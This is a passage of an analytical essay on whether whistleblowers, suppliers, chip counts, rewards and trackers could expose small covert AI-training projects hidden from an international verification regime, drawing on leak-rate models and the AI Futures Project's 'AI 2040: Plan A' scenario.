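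Another reader, Martin Robbins, objected that nobody could derive a general leak rate from three cases, one of which gave a rate more than 50 times as high as the others. The paper's editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest.

Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* raised a more basic problem, which also affects the record of secret weapons programmes. Grimes could count only secrets that came out, and leaving out the others makes his estimate of p too high. Grimes admitted this was possible but thought his inflated headcounts more than made up for it.

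Nobody can settle the argument without a list of secrets that were never exposed. But the conclusion about tiny teams doesn't depend on a precise leak rate. Even if the true rate were a hundred times Grimes's lowest estimate, 20 people would still have about a 96 percent chance of keeping quiet for five years.

### Would 20 chosen people behave like the average?

An operator who needs only 20 people can choose those with the most to lose and reject anyone with doubts, which would push p below the average for a large workforce. Each member of a small team also knows that the operator would have few suspects after a leak. Beri and Baker found that reporting damaged the career prospects of 43 to 57 percent of the well-known whistleblowers they studied, most of whom came from large organisations.

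Other factors could raise p. Each of the 20 would know more than an ordinary employee, so a single disclosure would be more useful, and none of them could assume that one of a thousand colleagues would speak up instead. Leaders can also fall out with each other, as Iraq's ruling family did before Hussein Kamel fled.

A foreign intelligence service can also raise the rate. At least two physicists who knew the plutonium bomb's design gave it to the Soviet Union. If 1,000 people knew the design for two years, which is only a guess, the rate would be 0.1 percent per person per year, or 250 times Grimes's lowest. Case officers may find this harder to repeat. Mulligan notes that security services could predict where an officer will meet a source, using the kind of AI that police have tried for predicting crimes.

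Staff turnover could also help expose a small project. One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's work, discussed below, expected that replacing leaders and ordinary staff would make somebody more likely to change their mind or leak. If a team of 20 replaced four people a year, 40 people would know about the project after five years. Counting former staff, the person-years of knowledge would rise from 100 to about 150, which helps the verifier only a little.

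The model's assumption that people decide independently whether to talk may be its weakest. Suppose one team of 20 in every ten is unhappy and has a p of 7 percent a year, while the other nine teams would never talk, so that p still averages 0.7 percent. The unhappy team would almost certainly leak within five years and the others would not, so the chance of exposing any given project would be about 10 percent, rather than the 50 percent in the table. People picked for loyalty by one leader probably are alike in how willing they are to talk.

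### What silence proves

Silence is good evidence only if somebody would probably have talked. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how good. Let q be the verifier's initial probability that a country has a hidden project, and L the chance that somebody would have exposed it by now. If nobody has, the probability falls to

q(1 − L) / (1 − qL)

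If q is 10 percent and p is Grimes's lowest rate, five years without a report lowers the probability that a project known to 100,000 people exists to 1.5 percent. For a project known to 1,000 people, the probability falls only to 9.8 percent, and for one known to 20, it stays at almost exactly 10 percent. If p were as high as 0.7 percent a year, the same five years would lower the probability of the 20-person project to about 5 percent.

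Silence should therefore reassure a verifier less about small projects than about large ones. If it initially assigned a 5 percent chance each to a project of 100,000 people and a project of 20, five years without reports would lower the chance of the large one to 0.7 percent and slightly raise that of the small one, to 5.2 percent.

Reports would also be less trustworthy. With a 10 percent chance that the project exists and a 0.04 percent chance that one of its 20 staff reports it, the verifier has a 0.004 percent chance of receiving a true report from inside. If the chance of a convincing false report over the same five years is 1 percent, only about one convincing report in 250 would be true. The verifier could still investigate, but it would need an easy first check, such as comparing chip serial numbers with sales records, before using an inspection.

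### A plan that expects some chips to stay hidden

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, includes a plan for hidden projects that nobody reports. The group, led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to locate almost all AI chips, move them into data centres that both can inspect, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

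The group expects to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly through chip companies' customer records, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Its writer, Scott Alexander, contributed some of the scenario's text. He reports that the group calculates China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, even if it hid the other 1.5 percent and used those chips for the most dangerous research it could.

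The plan's Covert Project Supplement starts with the diversion of chips. It considers a competent Chinese effort that begins a year before the agreement and tries to leave the United States no unambiguous evidence. It estimates that such an effort could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing (80 percent interval).

In the branch of the scenario where China tries this, its hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. Roughly half of that total goes to AI research, so the open projects have about 200 times as much computing for research as the hidden one.

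To succeed, the hidden project must stay undetected and make progress fast enough. The group puts the chance of both at less than 10 percent, in a passage that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog. That estimate could hold without near-certain detection. If the chance of detection were 80 percent, the overall chance of success would be under 10 percent even if the project had almost an even chance of moving fast enough. If nobody could detect the project, its chance of moving fast enough would itself have to be under 10 percent.

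The authors are very confident that no hidden project run by a handful of people would exist in their scenario by 2040, because they expect better lie detectors and verification technology by then. Without these advances, they are less sure, but they still think a project of that size would very likely be detected.

The leak model supports that caution. A site for 500,000 H100-equivalents is five times as large as the 100,000-chip facility, so with today's building methods about 1,600 builders might recognise its purpose. Over ten years, the chance that one of them would talk is 6 percent at Grimes's lowest rate and 98 percent at his highest. If robots reduced the number who knew to 200, the chance would be between 1 and 39 percent. The plan does help by slowing the hidden project, because people have twenty times as long to talk over ten years as they would during a six-month training run.

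### Can anyone trace 98.5 percent of the chips?

Past smuggling suggests it would be difficult. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI used indictments and investigative reporting to find evidence that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or been diverted to China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate for all smuggling, 660,000, was 3.3 percent of the world's total at the time, more than twice the share expected to remain untraced under Plan A.

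The comparison is somewhat unfair to the plan. Many of the smuggled chips may be in ordinary Chinese data centres, which the government could open to inspectors if it wanted an agreement. The 660,000 chips would also be only 0.3 percent of a stock of 200 million. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, say that about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centres that operators could declare, though the operators might not do so.

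### Replies to the plan

One reader did not see why a hidden project would need more than ten years to do what open companies could do in about one, especially since the plan requires companies to publish their research methods. An author replied that computing power is a main driver of progress and that the hidden project would have very little of it. The plan allows progress through more hardware but restricts progress through better algorithms, because a hidden project could copy those.

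Publishing research has another drawback, which the exchange did not cover. A hidden project that can read everyone else's methods needs fewer researchers of its own, so it has fewer potential whistleblowers.

Another reader feared that somebody would discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a dangerous AI on modest hardware. Alexander partly agrees. He writes that once university-scale hardware can train a dangerous AI, agreements between countries that don't trust each other become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

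A reader of the group's blog argued that China might gain from cheating even if its hidden project failed, because the agreement would have slowed America down. The reader is right about incentives, since a small chance of success will not deter a government that loses little by being caught. The reader also concluded that a covert project was much more likely than 10 percent, but that figure was the chance of success, not the chance that China would try.

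A fourth reader preferred destroying the factories and machines that make advanced chips. The reader thought that spies in that world would have more than a 70 percent chance of uncovering a covert project, and that other countries would then probably bomb it. The reader also believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, so a hidden project without new supplies would eventually run out of working chips. An author answered that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage in Plan A but might matter a great deal in a world that had given up its other chips. The 70 percent figure is a guess about that world, so it would be a mistake to apply it to Plan A.

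The authors disagreed about covert projects while writing. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* calls for other researchers to improve the analysis and look for more ways to prevent or detect such projects.

### Who is outside the team?

A team of 20 still has to get chips, power and a building, usually from people who have no loyalty to it. The table lists these people and when they might notice something.

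| Who | What they might notice | When | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers and shippers | A large order from a buyer nobody has heard of | Before the site opens | They may not know where the chips end up |
| Power and cooling suppliers | Equipment that doesn't suit the stated business | Months before the site opens | Many ordinary factories buy the same equipment |
| Former colleagues | A specialist who leaves and won't say where they work | During recruitment | Many people change jobs or keep their work private |
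| People who turned down a job | A vague but very well-paid offer | During recruitment | They may never learn what the job was |
| Neighbours | Building work, noise, guards | From construction onwards | A converted building may look and sound the same as before |
| Partners and relatives | Absences, sudden money, worry | Throughout | They have strong reasons to stay quiet |

Most of these chances to expose the project come early. Once the site is running and robots replace broken servers, few outsiders have any reason to go near it.

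Chip sellers sometimes describe their trade to reporters. CNAS (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, collects press accounts from Chinese dealers and smugglers. One had reportedly handled an order for servers with 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. The founder of a Chinese start-up estimated in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. These people exposed a market and its methods, but a verifier would also need the address of the building that houses the chips.

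Outsiders can find some deliveries without help from insiders. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. At $30,000 a chip, that is roughly 450 chips, less than half a percent of what a 100,000-chip site would need.

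A verifier can make weak signs more useful by combining them. Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary industrial sites, and 1 percent of them prompt a chip seller to report something suspicious and 1 percent prompt a power supplier to do so. Either kind of report alone would produce 100 false leads. If the two kinds were unrelated, only about one ordinary site would prompt both, but a hidden site with a 20 percent chance of prompting each would have only a 4 percent chance of prompting both. Requiring both reports would therefore save the verifier about 99 inspections but miss most of the hidden sites, so the verifier might start with sites that prompted both and then inspect those that prompted only one.

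### Count the chips while people still know where they are

The most promising remedy is to record where chips are before automation leaves fewer witnesses. Today sellers, drivers, installers and technicians can all say where a large shipment went. If a verifier asks them in ten years, some will have forgotten or died, and newer sites may have had no human installers.

An early count would also make later reports more useful, because a verifier could check any serial numbers in them against the count. If chips do wear out within several years, any missed in the first count would gradually lose their value, provided the verifier controlled the supply of new ones.

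The count could expose commercial secrets, such as how much computing a company has, but it would reveal little about private individuals. It would miss chips made in a state's secret factory, and a government that expected the count could hide chips beforehand. Plan A allows for a year of such preparation, and a longer warning would presumably let a government hide more.

### Could a rule require more people?

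Governments could require every large data centre to employ a minimum number of people with access to the machines and a protected right to report. An operator planning a secret site would ignore the rule, so it would mainly help at declared sites, where it would stop an operator from removing all the witnesses and then moving chips out or running forbidden work.

The staffing rule would also give outsiders something simple to report. A delivery driver who visited a 10-megawatt building and met only two guards could tell that it was breaking the rule without knowing anything about AI.

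Twenty people at $150,000 each would cost $3 million a year, less than 1 percent of the roughly $380 million it takes to build a site of that size. Choosing them is harder, because an operator that picks all 20 can pick loyal ones. An independent firm could employ some of them and move them between sites every year, so that more people would see each site and the firm's employees wouldn't depend on one operator for their careers. Companies would object that this also gives more people a chance to steal their models, a serious concern at a site holding dangerous models.

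### Much larger rewards

Ordinary rewards would do little to expose a tiny team. American employees exposed about three times as large a share of frauds in healthcare, where rewards are common, as in other industries. If a reward tripled Grimes's lowest leak rate, the chance of exposing a 20-person project within five years would rise from 0.04 to 0.12 percent. If it tripled his highest rate, the chance would be about 7 percent.

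Nobody has tested a reward of, say, $100 million with safe passage for a whole family. The verifier would have an advantage over the operator because it has to pay only the first person who reports, while the operator has to keep everyone quiet. Matching the reward for each member of a 20-person team would cost the operator $2 billion, two-thirds of the price of 100,000 chips. Paying only the first reporter would also make each team member wonder whether a colleague was about to claim the money.

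A government could respond with threats, which are cheaper than bribes. Rewards of this size would therefore work best against companies, and for members of a state project who could travel abroad. They would also make it more important to pay only after inspectors had found the site.

### Stings and trackers

Scher's proposal for sting operations might work better against a small project than against an established one, because the operator has to recruit people before it can rely on their loyalty. Suppose it approaches 100 candidates to recruit 20. If fear of a sting gave each candidate a 1 percent chance of reporting the approach, the chance of at least one report would be about 63 percent.

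The operator could avoid this risk by approaching only people it trusted, and a state could transfer staff from other secret work. Stings can also harm honest people. An officer who offers an unemployed researcher a fortune may prompt a crime that would not otherwise have happened, and researchers who fear a trap may turn down lawful jobs with secretive employers.

Authorities can use a similar method on hardware. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that American officials have secretly put location trackers in some advanced chip shipments they thought smugglers might divert. A tracker can lead investigators to a warehouse even if everyone there is loyal. Officials have used trackers only in shipments already under investigation, which intrudes on far fewer people than watching every AI researcher would.

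### Privacy and a culture of informing

As human witnesses disappear, governments will be tempted to replace them with records of everything that AI systems do. Plan A would give governments physical access to nearly all use of AI models, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review. Some providers could promise to keep no record of what customers typed, but the plan would cap this service at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. It would allow up to 100 million H100-equivalents with a weaker promise and 100 billion with no promise.

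The reviewer compares this to letting the government read every file on your computer, because in the scenario people use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. The plan has elaborate measures to keep either country from leaving the agreement, but the reviewer found none that would force a government to respect its own citizens' privacy. Another reader added that both governments would have good reason to adopt the plan without the privacy promises.

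One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would probably be worse in most of the alternatives, where fewer companies and countries would control the best AI and the public would know less about it, but added that the plan would still work if a much larger share of AI use were private. This suggests that much of the monitoring isn't essential for finding hidden projects. A verifier needs to know where the chips are and whether anyone is training a forbidden model, but has much less need to know what a politician asked an AI about a rival.

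Human reporting has its own dangers for liberty. If 1 percent of 10,000 AI researchers faced a false accusation each year, 100 innocent people a year would be investigated in the search for a team of 20. Some accusers would be mistaken, and others would want a reward or a colleague's job. Large rewards would lead to more false accusations. A legal duty to report would too, because people might report something harmless for fear of being punished if they stayed silent.

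Governments could also use the system for other purposes. China already pays citizens who report threats to national security, and a government could easily ask citizens to report critics of its AI policy too. The system would be harder to misuse if the office receiving reports accepted only those about violations of the agreement and sent them to an international body instead of the local police.

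The kind of report a verifier asked for would also matter. Inspectors can check a claim that 5,000 chips have left a warehouse, and a false one usually does little harm. Collecting claims that a colleague seems disloyal, which inspectors can't check, would teach people to watch what they say to each other at work.
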